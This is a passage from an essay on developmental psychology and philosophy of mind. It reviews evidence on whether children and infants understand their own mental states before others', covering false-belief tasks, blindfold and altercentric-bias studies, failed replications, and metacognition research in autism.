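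Sobel also suggests that children pay more attention to other people's mental states during their fifth year, which would make the other question easier rather than the self question harder. The other question could also be easier because children can answer it without understanding false beliefs. Fabricius, Gonzales and Pesch (2021), in *Perceptual access reasoning (PAR) in developing a representational theory of mind*, argue that young children pass false-belief tasks this way. The children reason that a person who hasn't seen inside the box doesn't know what is in it and will therefore get it wrong. They consider only two possible answers, so they say "crayons".

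The evidence for this comes from tasks where the other person's belief is true. Suppose the experimenter shows a child pencils in a sweet box, then takes them out and puts sweets back in. A newcomer will think, correctly, that the box holds sweets. Many four- and five-year-olds who pass the false-belief task say that the newcomer will think it holds pencils. If they are using this rule, it could also help explain Sobel's result. The rule applies easily to a friend who hasn't seen the candles, but less easily to the child herself, who has seen them. In that case, the older children's success with the question about the friend wouldn't show that they understand other people's beliefs better than their own.

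Introspection isn't needed to explain the younger children's advantage on the self question either. The children said "crayons" aloud a minute earlier and may remember saying it, but nobody has told them what the friend would say.

### Why the self question is partly a memory test

The self question has to be about a belief the child has given up. Saltmarsh quotes Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that a verb meaning "to believe falsely" would have no significant use in the first person present. A child can say that her friend wrongly thinks there are crayons in the box, but she can't sensibly say the same of herself, because she stops believing it once she sees that it is wrong.

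Some studies suggest that three-year-olds do as badly when asked what they *said* was in the box as when asked what they *thought* was in it. A child doesn't need introspection to know what she said, because she said it aloud. Her failure therefore can't be due only to a lack of access to her own mind.

Barreau and Morton (1999), in *Pulling smarties out of a bag*, proposed that the new information overwrites the old in a young child's limited working memory. If so, she should do better when she has a chance to store the first belief before she learns the truth. They tested 30 children with a tube of Smarties, a brand of chocolate sweet:

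1. The child said that there were Smarties in the tube.
2. The experimenter emptied the tube into a bag without letting the child see the contents, showed her that the tube was now empty, and put it away.
3. The child said that there were Smarties in the bag.
4. The experimenter opened the bag, which held marbles.
5. The experimenter asked what the child had thought was in the bag, and then what she had thought was in the tube. There were also questions about what had really been in each.

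Ten children answered correctly about the bag and 18 about the tube. Barreau and Morton had predicted this improvement, because putting the tube away should have led the children to store that part of the episode. When they repeated the procedure a week later with a pencil, the numbers rose to 21 and 25. In the first session, eight children had swapped the answers about the bag, saying they had thought it held marbles and that it really held Smarties. These children evidently still remembered their earlier belief but couldn't match it to the right question.

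Some other reminders also help. In one set of studies, children said what they thought was in the tube and then posted a picture of Smarties in a box. Later, 86 per cent of them reported their belief correctly, compared with 44 per cent of children who posted real Smarties. In another version, some children who had just eaten the sweets claimed that they had expected pencils. Saltmarsh filmed children during the task and played the film back to them. They did best when they could hear themselves saying what they thought was in the tube, and further experiments indicated that they weren't just repeating the words.

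These reminders help a child remember what happened earlier but don't give her a new way to look into her own mind, so much of the difficulty is probably in remembering. Gopnik could reply that a reminder would also help a child with a shaky concept of belief, and this may be true of some children. But we can no longer safely conclude from answers to the ordinary self question that three-year-olds can't introspect their beliefs.

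### Knowing and not knowing

Questions about what a child knows now avoid the problem of memory. Sobel describes a 2017 study by Harris, Bei Yang and Yixin Cui of how two- and three-year-olds talk about knowledge. The children said that they didn't know something more often than they said that another person didn't. They also asked whether other people knew something more often than they asked whether they knew it themselves. This suggests that they noticed their own ignorance before other people's. But a child may say "I don't know" just because she has no answer, much as Gordon's child in the toy shop says "I want this one" to get the toy.

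Gonzales, Fabricius and Kupfer tested the same idea more strictly in *Introspection Plays an Early Role in Children's Explicit Theory of Mind Development* (2018), using boxes to study how 236 children reported seeing and knowing. At age two or three, children could correctly report whether they themselves saw something. About ten months later, at age three or four, they could correctly report whether they knew it. In each case, they took another seven months to attribute the same state correctly to someone else.

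Four studies from the late 1980s and 1990 disagreed about whether this gap exists. Gonzales (2015), in *The Role of Introspection in Children's Developing Theory of Mind*, attributes the results of the two that found no gap to their methods. In these studies, either the child or another person looked into a box, and the child then said whether each of them knew what was inside. One researcher gave credit for self-knowledge if a child who had looked said that she knew and the other person didn't. To get credit for knowledge of others, the child had to say the reverse when the other person had looked. Both scores therefore combined an answer about the child with one about the other person, so a child who could report only her own knowledge would do equally well on both. The other study began with practice questions about coloured tokens, which may have taught children to give the opposite answer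 about the other person. This second explanation is more speculative, but Gonzales found the gap again in new experiments with 66 and 43 children.

These results are better evidence for privileged access than the crayon-box findings. A child can see who has looked into a box, so if she relied only on the rule that looking leads to knowing, she should judge her own knowledge and other people's equally well. Children seem to have some extra information about themselves.

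That information may not be very good. In *Escape From Metaignorance* (2012), Rohwer, Kloo and Perner asked 92 children between about three and seven whether they knew which toy was in a box. If they had seen no toys, even three-year-olds generally admitted that they didn't know. But if the experimenter showed them two toys and then put one in the box behind a screen, children under about five often claimed to know which it was. Of the 92 children, 79 admitted ignorance on both trials when they had seen no toys, compared with 47 when they had seen two.

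One explanation is that young children check whether a plausible answer comes to mind, and take this as a sign that they know. Another is that they consider how likely they are to be wrong, and a guess between two toys seems fairly safe. In a second experiment, with 101 children, Rohwer and colleagues showed more toys, which made guessing riskier, but children under five gave similar answers. This favours the first explanation.

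Carruthers can therefore accept that children are better at reporting their own knowledge, because the child can interpret a private cue, the word "pig" occurring to her. A believer in introspection can answer that knowledge is an unfair test, because knowing something requires being right, and nobody can find out by looking inward whether they are right. Perhaps the child correctly detects a belief that the pig is in the box and wrongly calls it knowledge. But when children claimed to know, the experimenters also asked whether they were just guessing, and gave them credit if they admitted it. If introspection shows people how certain they are, as Goldman thinks, it is surprising that so many children did not admit to guessing, unless they really were certain.

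Children may also respond to their own ignorance before they can report it. In *Young Children's Sensitivity to Their Own Ignorance in Informing Others* (2016), Kim, Paulus and colleagues told 36 three- and four-year-olds that a man called Max wanted to know what was in the box. The children could tell him or leave it to the experimenter. They agreed to tell him on 63 per cent of trials when they had seen the toy go in, 47 per cent when they had seen two possible toys, and 33 per cent when they had seen none. When the experimenter later asked them directly what they knew, they again overestimated their knowledge in the two-toy case.

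The children's uncertainty affected what they did, which is metacognition in the wide sense that some psychologists use. But they needn't have thought of themselves as uncertain. A self-first account can explain mindreading only if children recognise their own states and are not merely guided by them.

### Perner's test of simulation

Sobel's results and the studies of knowledge bear mainly on whether self-knowledge comes first. Perner (1994), in *The Necessity and Impossibility of Simulation*, describes an experiment that tests whether children simulate other people at all. He and Deborrah Howes told five- and six-year-olds a story in which John tells Mary that he will put some chocolates in one of two places. While she is away, he puts them on the top shelf. He then leaves, and someone else moves them to the bottom shelf. The experimenters asked three questions:

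- Where does John think the chocolates are?
- If we ask John whether he knows where the chocolates are, what will he say?
- If we ask Mary whether John knows where the chocolates are, what will she say?

Children easily answered that John thinks the chocolates are on the top shelf. But they tended to say that John would deny knowing where they were, and that Mary would deny it too.

This is hard to explain if the children were simulating John. A child who imagines having put the chocolates on the top shelf and gone out to play can say where she thinks they are. If she is still imagining being John when someone asks whether she knows where they are, she should say yes. Simulation theorists also cannot explain the result by saying that the children used the wrong pretend inputs, since their first answer shows that they had the right ones.

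Gordon objected that the argument assumes introspection, which his version of simulation does not require. Perner replied that it doesn't, because a child imagining being John can say "yes, I know" without examining her own mind. Gordon also suggested that children imagine John having doubts because their own knowledge that he is wrong affects the simulation. Perner answered that younger children worry less about uncertainty and often treat their own guesses as knowledge, so they should make this mistake less often than older ones.

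The reply addresses the idea that children credit John with doubts, but it doesn't address leakage. A child knows that John doesn't really know where the chocolates are, and she may attribute that judgement to John himself. The problem for Gordon is that leakage should also affect children's answers about where John thinks the chocolates are. The children knew that the chocolates were on the bottom shelf, yet they kept that knowledge out of their answers.

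Harris worried that younger children might take a question about what John will say as a question about whether he will be right. Perner and a colleague therefore tested 30 more children, aged between four years eight months and five years five months, with explicit alternatives and pictures of John giving each answer. Seventy per cent correctly predicted where John would say the chocolates were, but only 33 per cent correctly predicted what he would say about his own knowledge, and 37 per cent what Mary would say about John's knowledge. Thirteen children got the location question right and the question about what John would say about his own knowledge wrong, while only two did the opposite.

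Mary's answer should also have been harder to simulate than John's, since the child would have to imagine being Mary imagining John. Children found it no harder, though Perner didn't regard this as conclusive. A theory-theorist can say that both questions require the child to understand beliefs about knowledge, which children come to understand later than beliefs about chocolates.

Perner finds simulation plausible in some cases, such as Tom's belief about Fido, where we can reason from Tom's premises ourselves and need only the content of his belief. In John's case we need to know which attitude he has, and Perner doubts that we can learn this by simulation. Imagining a dark alley can produce enough real fear to recognise, but imagining that the chocolates are on the top shelf doesn't produce a real belief. To treat the imagined state as a belief and not as more pretending, the child has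 to decide beforehand that John believes it, and this takes some theory. Goldman also needs to answer this objection, because introspection lets the clerk classify her pretend annoyance correctly more easily than it lets her work out whether Mr Tees believes something or is only supposing it.

### Which accounts the children's answers affect

Carruthers is largely right that childhood data can't settle the dispute, at least for his own theory. He can attribute children's early advantage in reporting their own knowledge to better evidence. If children later do better with other people's beliefs, he can say that what they now know about the box misled them about their own beliefs.

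Gopnik's position is more vulnerable because she relied on the parallel between the two kinds of error. A child who applies one theory to everyone should do about equally well on both questions unless something else makes one of them easier. Her account needs such extra factors to explain Sobel's crossover and the seven-month gap for seeing and knowing. These factors are easy to propose, and most of the improvement with age is still common to both questions, but the parallel is no longer much of an argument against introspection.

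Among simulation theories, the studies of seeing and knowing support Harris's most, since he had predicted that children would report their own current states first. The studies also fit Goldman's claim that self-attribution comes earlier in childhood. Older preschoolers do better with another person's false belief than with their own past one, which neither Harris nor Goldman predicted. This finding doesn't directly contradict their theories, because a child who simulates a friend has to recognise the state she is imagining now, not remember one she had earlier. Perner's experiment is more of a problem for both theories, and for Gordon's, at least as accounts of how children decide what someone else knows.

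Nichols and Stich propose a separate mechanism for monitoring one's own mental states, which allows children to develop the ability to report their own and others' false beliefs at different ages. But they too need memory to explain how children answer the question about themselves. A better test would ask young children about something they want or think at that moment, when nothing they have seen, said or done reveals it. The experimenter would then need some other way to check their answers.

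## Whether infants start from their own or others' perspective

Children under two can't answer questions about what they or other people believe, so researchers infer what they expect from where they look, how long they look and how much their pupils dilate. In some of these experiments, infants seem to use their own experience to work out what another person can see, as self-first accounts would predict. In other experiments, infants under one seem to remember events as someone else saw them and to forget what they saw alone.

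### Blindfolds and barriers

One-year-olds often look where an adult turns to look. They do so less often if her eyes are closed, but at twelve months a blindfold doesn't yet have the same effect. Meltzoff and Brooks (2008), in *Self-Experience as a Mechanism for Learning About Others*, suggested that infants treat the two differently because they have often shut their own eyes and noticed that they couldn't see, but have little experience of blindfolds.

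To test this, they gave 96 twelve-month-olds different experiences with a black cloth. For one group, the experimenter repeatedly held the cloth in front of the infant's eyes while asking where a toy was. A second group played the same game with a cloth that had a window cut in it, and a third only played with the cloth on the table. The experimenter then pulled a blindfold over her own eyes and turned her head towards one of two objects. Infants whose view the cloth had blocked followed her head turns significantly less than infants in the other two groups.

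In a second experiment, some eighteen-month-olds had the opposite experience, playing with a trick blindfold that looked opaque but that they could see through. Afterwards, they followed a blindfolded adult's gaze more than other infants did. Brooks explained in a University of Washington announcement that babies who can see through the blindfold assume that the other person can too.

In 2011 the psychologist Atsushi Senju and several colleagues used trick blindfolds to find out whether infants would also expect a person to act on a false belief. Half of their 36 eighteen-month-olds played with an opaque blindfold and half with a trick one. All of them then watched a video that ended like this:

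1. A puppet puts a toy in the left-hand box while a woman watches.
2. The woman puts on a blindfold like the one the infant has played with.
3. The puppet takes the toy out of the box and leaves with it.
4. The woman takes off the blindfold. Lights and a chime signal that she is about to reach through one of two windows, each above a box.

If the blindfold is opaque, the woman should still think the toy is in the left-hand box, but if she can see through it, she has no reason to prefer either box. Fourteen of the 18 infants who had played with the opaque blindfold looked first at the left-hand window, compared with six of the 18 who had played with the trick one.

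Kano, Krupenye and colleagues adapted this test for great apes in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (2019). Some apes learned that a new barrier was opaque, while others learned that they could see through a barrier that looked the same from a distance. All the apes then watched a video in which a man hid behind such a barrier while someone moved an object and took it away. Only the apes that had found the barrier opaque looked towards where he would wrongly expect the object to be.

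### What the training rules out

Critics of earlier infant experiments had argued that infants might pass them by following rules about behaviour, such as "people look for things where they last faced them". Different beliefs usually come with different behaviour, so it is hard to tell whether an infant is responding to the belief or the behaviour. In the blindfold and barrier studies, both groups watched the same video, so the actor's behaviour can't explain why the groups expected different things. The infants in Senju's study also had no chance to learn how people behave in these blindfolds, since they hadn't seen anyone wear one before the video.

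The blindfold training also avoids a problem with an older method. After wearing Velcro mittens that pick up toys, three-month-olds seem to understand an adult's reaching better. But as Meltzoff and Brooks explain, other researchers got much the same effect by showing infants a Velcro-tipped rod picking up toys, so the infants may have learned from watching contact between two objects. An infant can't watch her own face while a blindfold covers it, so to learn from the training she has to use what happened to her own view.

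Senju's team acknowledged that their results didn't show whether the infants attributed a belief to the woman or only registered what she had and hadn't seen.

A more serious gap for self-first accounts is that none of these experiments tests whether infants or apes recognise their own mental states, as Goldman's simulator must do before projecting them onto someone else. An infant who plays with the opaque cloth may learn "I can't see the toy", which is self-knowledge, or "this cloth hides things", which is knowledge about the cloth. If she learned the second, she could combine it with a general understanding that people don't know about what is hidden from them, and a theory-theorist would readily accept that explanation.

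Meltzoff and Brooks think infants see other people as "like me" and that this comparison works in both directions, so they don't claim that understanding always runs from self to other. An infant who copies an action she has never performed is learning from someone else what she can do. The blindfold studies are therefore good evidence that infants use their own experience to interpret others, but only weak evidence that doing so depends on knowing their own minds.

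### Southgate's altercentric hypothesis

In 2020 the psychologist Victoria Southgate proposed that infants start from other people's perspectives. She was trying to explain why infants in their first or second year seemed to anticipate what a person with a false belief would do in several experiments, even though three-year-olds fail verbal false-belief tasks. Three-year-olds supposedly fail because they can't set aside what they themselves know, but infants are even worse at suppressing a response.

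Southgate's answer is that young infants have nothing to set aside. They have an altercentric bias, a tendency to encode or remember events as another person witnessed them instead of as they witnessed them themselves. Suppose that an infant and a woman watch a ball roll behind the left-hand of two screens. The bias would work as follows:

1. The infant follows the woman's attention to the ball and forms a strong memory of it behind the left-hand screen.
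2. The woman leaves, and the ball rolls behind the right-hand screen. The infant sees this alone and forms a weaker memory of it.
3. The stronger memory wins, so the infant now takes the ball to be on the left.
4. The woman comes back. The infant expects her to look on the left, because that is where the infant thinks the ball is.

The infant predicts correctly because she is mistaken about where the ball is. She never holds two conflicting views of its location.

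Southgate argues that infants are biased toward other people's perspectives because others' attention strongly affects what infants take in, and because infants don't yet have a concept of self that would make their own experiences stand out. This concept develops between about 18 and 24 months. Children's own perspective then starts to dominate, and they remain egocentric until about four, when they can manage both perspectives. The early bias might be useful because a baby who can't do much for herself benefits from learning about whatever adults find worth attending to.

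### Where infants remember the ball

The hypothesis predicts that young infants will be wrong about where an object is if someone else missed its last move. In *An initial but receding altercentric bias in preverbal infants' memory*, Manea, Kampis and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction with 351 infants. A conveyor belt carried a ball behind one screen and then behind another. One screen then dropped to reveal an empty space. Infants tend to look longer at things that surprise them, so a long look at the empty space suggests they expected the ball to be there.

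With nobody else in the scene, eight-month-olds looked longer when the ball was missing from its last location, at least as measured by their first uninterrupted look. When a woman watched the first move and a curtain then hid her before the second, the infants instead looked longer if the ball was missing from its *first* location. The researchers tested 32 infants in this condition and another 32 in an identical replication. The woman's disappearance doesn't seem to have distracted them, since they watched the ball for about 82 per cent of its second move whether or not she had been there.

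Other conditions are harder to explain. If the woman watched both moves, or only the second, she and the infant agreed about where the ball was, and the infant should have remembered it especially well. But eight-month-olds showed no expectation either way. When Manea and colleagues looked through the data afterwards, they found that infants who divided their attention between the woman and the ball did expect it at its last location, while those who watched mainly the ball did not. This fits the idea that infants remember what others attend to, but the researchers hadn't predicted it. If infants generally have trouble following a scene with a person in it, that would also explain why they showed no expectation, but not why they expected the ball in the wrong place when the woman missed the second move.

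The 96 twelve-month-olds did not show the bias. When the woman had missed the last move, the infants had no clear expectation about the ball. When she had seen only the last move, they remembered it correctly on one of the two measures.

Tebbe, Rothmaler and colleagues (2025), in *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory*, repeated the test but measured how much infants' pupils widened, a sign of surprise. They showed 97 nine-month-olds and 79 eighteen-month-olds an object that moved from one hiding place to another and then reappeared from either its real location or its original one. When the agent had missed the move, nine-month-olds' pupils widened more if the object reappeared from its real location. The Bayes factor was about 16, meaning that the data were about 16 times as probable if there was a difference as if there was none. Nine-month-olds did not show this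 effect when the agent had seen the move. Eighteen-month-olds showed the opposite pattern for part of the time and seemed to remember the object correctly.

This is good support for the memory error, since it comes from another laboratory's videos and a different measure. But Tebbe and colleagues also tested the last step of Southgate's explanation, that the error helps infants predict what people will do. In a second set of videos, the agent reached for the object. When she had a false belief, nine-month-olds' pupils were no wider if she reached for the wrong place than if she reached for the right one. Infants who made the memory error were no better at predicting her actions. Eighteen-month-olds looked towards the object's real location before she reached, even when she had missed the move. The experiment wasn't designed to give infants the best chance of predicting actions, but it provided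 no evidence that they make the predictions the hypothesis was meant to explain.

It is also unclear whose perspective the younger infants were remembering. Wolf (2024), in *Self-Other Perspective Taking and the Development of Perspective Understanding*, points out that the infant and the woman saw the first hiding together. Infants may give extra weight to events they share with someone, a "we-bias", without preferring another person's view to their own. To separate these two explanations, researchers would need an event that only the other person saw at the time.

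Wolf suggests that infants encode their own and others' perspectives about equally, and that the situation determines which one guides them. A person in full view makes her perspective prominent, while a question about an object draws attention to where the object really is. Some experiments in which adults ask for toys fit this better than they fit a general bias towards others. *The primacy of social over visual perspective-taking* describes one in which twelve-month-olds who knew all the toys equally well gave an excited adult the toy that was new to her. In another, one toy was new to the infant and a different one was new to the adult. Thirteen-month-olds chose the toy new to themselves, and only nineteen-month-olds chose the one new to the adult. Southgate can reply that the bias has faded by thirteen months, so similar experiments with younger infants would be more informative, though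 an eight-month-old may not hand over a toy on request.

### Before and after mirror self-recognition

Southgate also predicts that infants' own perspective becomes more important to them as they develop a concept of themselves. In the usual test of this concept, an experimenter secretly puts a coloured mark on the infant's face and then shows the infant a mirror. From about 18 months, some infants pass by touching the mark on their own face. Researchers often also count saying "me" or their own name as a pass. Infants who pass are more likely to use words such as "mine" and to show embarrassment, so passing probably reflects more than learning how mirrors work. But the test directly measures whether an infant recognises how she looks, not whether she knows what she believes or wants.

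*Emerging Self-Representation Presents a Challenge When Perspectives Conflict* (Yeung, Askitis and colleagues, 2022) compared 25 eighteen-month-olds who passed a mirror self-recognition test with 25 who didn't. While a curtain hid an agent, a ball jumped either into a second box or out of the scene. The researchers expected more conflict in the first case, because the ball was still in the scene to remind infants of what they knew. They took wider pupils as a sign of conflict.

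When they averaged pupil size over long stretches of the video, they found no differences. A more detailed analysis, also planned in advance, found that mirror recognisers' pupils were wider for a little under a second shortly before the agent would have reached for a box. When they analysed each kind of trial separately, they found this difference only when the ball was still in the scene. But the difference between the groups was not significantly larger in those trials than in the others, so the experiment doesn't clearly support the prediction about the amount of conflict. Wider pupils can also reflect effort or surprise.

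The infants who failed the mirror test are a bigger problem. If they had no competing perspective of their own, they should have been good at anticipating where the agent would look. When the ball was in the second box, they looked first at the correct box on only 36 per cent of trials, so they usually looked first at the box that held the ball. Yeung and colleagues suggest that these infants were just reacting to the lights, because they moved their eyes faster than the mirror recognisers did. But both boxes lit up, and it is hard to see why the infants would favour the one with the ball unless they had some memory of where it had gone.

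More direct evidence for a change in memory comes from Grosse Wiesmann, Rothmaler and colleagues (2025), in *The self-reference memory bias is preceded by an other-reference bias in infancy*. They showed a series of unfamiliar handmade toys to 73 infants aged about 18 months. The experimenter put some toys in the infant's box, saying the infant could play with them later, and put the others in a box belonging to a puppet called Sven. The infants then saw a photograph of each toy beside a slightly altered version. If they consistently looked longer at one of the two, they must have remembered the original.

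The 37 infants who failed the mirror test looked longer at the original version of Sven's toys but showed no preference with their own. The 34 who passed did better with their own toys than with Sven's, but the evidence for this difference was weak, and they didn't reliably remember even their own toys. The two groups didn't differ in age or in their ability to suppress a response. In a second experiment with 82 children between 20 and 40 months, nearly all old enough to recognise themselves, the children remembered their own toys but not Sven's.

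Grosse Wiesmann and colleagues had predicted that infants who recognised themselves would show an advantage for their own toys. They had not predicted that the other infants would show one for Sven's toys, so another laboratory should replicate that finding before researchers rely on it heavily. The finding also doesn't fit well with the ball experiments, in which the bias had disappeared by 12 months. Perhaps infants stop mistaking where objects are before they stop paying special attention to other people's belongings. If so, several biases may fade at different ages, and the growth of a single self-concept would explain them less well.

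### Failed replications

The blindfold study by Senju's team and the ape study both relied on anticipatory looking, in which a participant looks towards where someone is about to act. Senju's video was similar to one that he, Southgate and Gergely Csibra had used in a well-known 2007 study, where most of the 20 two-year-olds in the analysis looked where a woman with a false belief would reach.

Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, repeated the 2007 experiment with 160 children in Copenhagen and Budapest, with Southgate and Csibra on the team. Of the 49 children who met the criteria for the main analysis, 22 looked first at the correct side, about what guessing would produce. Many children hadn't anticipated the woman reaching for the ball even in an earlier trial, when she knew where it was. The researchers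 concluded that the method doesn't reliably get two-year-olds to predict actions, so it can't show whether they understand false beliefs.

Other researchers have had similar trouble. In *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018) failed to reproduce the 2007 result, first with 48 two- and three-year-olds and then with 78 children aged 25 months. In *Eighteen-month-olds' memory interference and distraction in a modified A-not-B task*, only seven of 22 infants looked first at the location that matched the actor's false belief.

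The largest test so far comes from ManyBabies, a collaboration between infant laboratories. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) tested 703 adults and 521 toddlers between 18 and 27 months. They asked only whether people look differently when an agent knows something than when she doesn't, which should be easier than understanding a false belief. Adults did. Toddlers could anticipate an agent's simple goals, but they didn't distinguish knowledge from ignorance as predicted. They tended to look towards the real hiding place in both cases, and more so when the agent was ignorant. The videos may have confused the toddlers, so this doesn't prove that they can't tell knowledge from ignorance.

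These failures weaken the 2011 blindfold result considerably, because it came from 36 infants and nearly the same method. The ape result needs replication for a similar reason, though experiments with human toddlers don't directly show how well the method works with apes. Meltzoff and Brooks's findings are safer because their experiments recorded whether infants turned to follow a real adult's head, which didn't require the infants to predict anything.

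The main evidence for an altercentric bias comes from measures other than anticipatory looking. Manea and colleagues timed how long infants looked at an outcome, Tebbe and colleagues relied mostly on pupil size, and Grosse Wiesmann and colleagues compared looks at two pictures. The failures with anticipatory looking still weaken the hypothesis indirectly, because Southgate proposed it to explain why infants succeed at false-belief tests. If they don't reliably succeed, there is less to explain. Wolf adds that the hypothesis implies a U-shaped development, in which infants do well, get worse as they become aware of themselves, and improve again at about four. A review of the published experiments found a slight decline with age that wasn't statistically significant.

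### From memory to mindreading

Even if the altercentric bias is real, it doesn't establish a mindreading-first account. An infant who misremembers the ball has attributed no mental state to anybody, because her memory is about the ball. Manea and colleagues themselves explain that infants can benefit from following another person's attention without representing it as that person's perspective. Wolf agrees with Southgate on this point, although they disagree about the bias.

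The infant would predict other people's behaviour in a rather self-centred way. She expects the woman to look on the left because she herself takes the ball to be there. Other people have influenced what she remembers, but she uses her own view of the world to predict what they will do, without allowing for the possibility that theirs is different. Gordon could describe this as simulation in its simplest form, with no adjustment for the other person and no introspection.

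Southgate's hypothesis makes it harder to use infants as evidence against Goldman. If infants under one could attribute false beliefs to other people while having no concept of themselves, that would be strong evidence against his claim that self-attribution comes first. But the memory bias Southgate proposes could make infants appear to understand false beliefs without attributing any, and the better it explains their behaviour, the less reason there is to think that they are reading minds.

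The fact that infants are late to recognise themselves in mirrors does not show that they lack introspection. An infant could have some introspective access to her desire for a toy and still not realise that the marked face in the mirror is hers. Goldman would have to say what kind of self-concept she needs to think "I want that", but there is no obvious reason why it should include knowing what she looks like.

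Wolf describes one way that children might get from these early abilities to real mindreading. At first, an infant has something like two files on the ball, one placing it on the left and the other on the right. The woman's presence may call up the first file, but the infant doesn't label it as the woman's view or the second as her own. Once the child is aware of herself, she can start to label the second file as hers. She also has to label the first as the woman's and recognise that both are about the same ball, which Wolf thinks happens at about four. Wolf only sketches this account and doesn't explain how a child finds out what she believes. But if it is right, children may need to contrast their own view with someone else's before they can understand either as a view, and it would be misleading to say that they fully understand either their own mind or other people's first.

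## What autism and dual-task experiments show about a shared mechanism

Experiments on infants and preschoolers leave it unclear whether people use one mechanism to understand both themselves and others. Researchers have also tested older children and adults in whom one of these two abilities is weak or occupied by another task. They look for a dissociation, in which one ability fails while the other still works. The four accounts disagree about which dissociations can occur, and about whether reading someone else's mind should interfere with reporting on one's own.

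| Account | Can mindreading fail while self-knowledge survives? | Can self-knowledge fail while mindreading survives? | Should a mindreading task interfere with reports about oneself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two mechanisms | Yes | Yes | No |
| One mechanism, two modes of access | Only if the evidence about others is poor | Yes, if the inner channel fails | Yes |
| Self-first | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mindreading-first | Only if the evidence about others is poor | Only if the private evidence is poor | Yes |

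If self-knowledge and mindreading use separate mechanisms, an injury could damage either ability and spare the other, as it can with sight and hearing. People working out someone else's feelings could also still report their own beliefs, provided they had enough attention left to answer the question.

On the self-first account, Goldman's airline clerk could lose the ability to imagine being Mr Tees and still know when she herself was annoyed. But if she couldn't tell when she was annoyed, she shouldn't be able to tell when Mr Tees was, unless she could work it out from theory alone. Simulating someone should also interfere with her other uses of introspection, because she introspects whenever she simulates.

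The other two accounts hold that people understand their own minds and other people's with a single faculty, so damaging that faculty, or occupying it with another task, should impair both abilities. Any difference between the two abilities must come from the information the faculty receives. A man who avoids looking at faces will have poor evidence about other people but may still have good evidence about himself. If people have an inner channel to their own attitudes, damage to it could leave someone able to understand only others. On Carruthers's account, a person with little inner speech or imagery could know her own mind less well than her skill at reading other minds might suggest. An uneven pattern therefore doesn't refute a single faculty unless the person had equally good evidence about their own mind and other people's.

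### A separate monitor or a shared faculty

Nichols and Stich distinguish between detecting a mental state and reasoning about it. Both require theory of mind when the mental state is someone else's. But the man in the living room needs only his monitor to detect that he believes the book is in the study. Nichols and Stich suggest that people have similar monitors for other attitudes, such as desires and intentions, and another for perceptions. To explain why he believes the book is there, or to predict how he'd feel if it were missing, the man has to reason about his mental states with the same theory of mind that he applies to his friend. So someone whose theory of mind was badly damaged should still be able to say what he believes, but should have trouble saying why.

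In the account of one mechanism with two modes of access, self-knowledge depends more on the shared faculty. The psychologists Uta Frith and Francesca Happé developed the idea behind it in 1999, when they argued that autistic people's difficulties with understanding other minds extend to their own. When the man decides to fetch the book, an inner channel carries information about the decision to the faculty, which applies the concept of deciding. When his friend watches him glance at the door, the friend's faculty applies the same concept but has to infer the decision from the glance. Without that concept, the channel would be useless to the man. Nichols and Stich's monitor doesn't need the rest of the mindreading system in this way, because it adds "I believe that" to a belief by itself.

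Both accounts rely heavily on evidence from autism, a developmental condition that clinicians diagnose from difficulties with social communication and restricted or repetitive behaviour. On average, autistic people do worse than others on mindreading tests, though many autistic adults do well. Nichols and Stich argued that self-knowledge survives in autism. Part of their evidence came from a study in which three autistic adults carried Hurlburt's beeper and described their inner experience, mostly as visual images. This isn't strong evidence for a monitor of beliefs, because the diagnosis doesn't show that a particular volunteer is poor at mindreading, and Carruthers already accepts that people have direct access to images.

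### Autistic people's beliefs about their own beliefs

The unexpected contents task may not be a better test, because children may answer the self question by remembering what they said aloud. Williams and Happé took up this problem in a false-belief study that compared children with and without autism and whose title contrasts "What did I say?" with "What did I think?". Because of this problem, Nichols and Stich can't safely count an autistic child's correct answer to the self question as evidence of intact self-knowledge.

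Williams, Lind and Happé (2009), in *Metacognition may be more impaired than mindreading in autism*, agreed with Carruthers that two-mechanism and self-first accounts both fit the evidence from autism badly. But they thought the evidence favoured one mechanism with two modes of access over Carruthers's view. Greater impairment in metacognition than in mindreading would be hard to explain on his view. If people understand themselves by turning mindreading on themselves, with inner speech and imagery to help, they should usually understand themselves at least as well as they understand others. If they also have an inner channel, a fault in it could make their self-knowledge worse than their knowledge of others.

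Carruthers could reply that the private evidence might be poorer in autism, or that autistic people might use it less. Parents and teachers may also spend more time explaining other people's minds to an autistic child than the child's own. To rule out these possibilities, researchers would have to find people with ample inner speech and imagery who still knew less about their own attitudes than about other people's.

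### Saying "yes" and clicking on a triangle

Psychologists have since turned to tasks that don't depend on remembering an abandoned belief. People make many small judgements, and researchers measure how well their confidence distinguishes the right ones from the wrong ones. *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* (Nicholson, Williams and colleagues, 2020) used this method with 25 autistic and 25 comparison children and adolescents, whose average age was about 13. Carruthers was one of the five researchers, and the experiments tested his proposals that people use a single faculty to understand their own minds and those of others, and that the betting tasks psychologists give to monkeys don't require metacognition.

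Each participant did two versions of the task, with 60 trials in each:

1. Two patches appeared on a screen, and the participant had three seconds to click on the lighter one. In another version, the task was to find the patch with more pixels.
2. In the gambling task, a triangle and a circle then appeared. Clicking on the triangle won 30 points if the choice of patch was right and lost 30 if it was wrong. With the circle, the stake was only 10.
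3. In the confidence task, the screen instead asked "Are you confident?" Answering "yes" had the same consequences as the triangle, and "no" the same as the circle.

The two tasks had identical stakes, but only the confidence task asked participants about themselves. The researchers avoided mentioning confidence when they explained the gambling task, and always gave it first so that participants wouldn't carry over a strategy from the confidence task.

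Someone who sees the patches more clearly has an easier time judging when she is right. To allow for this, the researchers compared two quantities from signal detection theory. The first, *d*′, measures how well a person tells the patches apart. The second, meta-*d*′, is the value of *d*′ that would explain how well her confidence separates right from wrong choices if she had used all the information behind those choices. The main result was the ratio

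meta-*d*′ / *d*′.

A ratio of 1 means her confidence reflects all the information behind her choices, and 0 means it doesn't track her accuracy at all.

The autistic and comparison groups were equally good at telling the patches apart. In the confidence task, the average ratio was 0.51 in the autistic group and 1.45 in the comparison group, a moderate difference (*d* = 0.67, where *d* is the gap between averages in standard deviations). In the gambling task, the autistic group's average was higher, 1.04 against 0.60, but the difference was not significant. So on average the autistic participants bet as sensibly as the others, and were less accurate only when saying whether they were confident.

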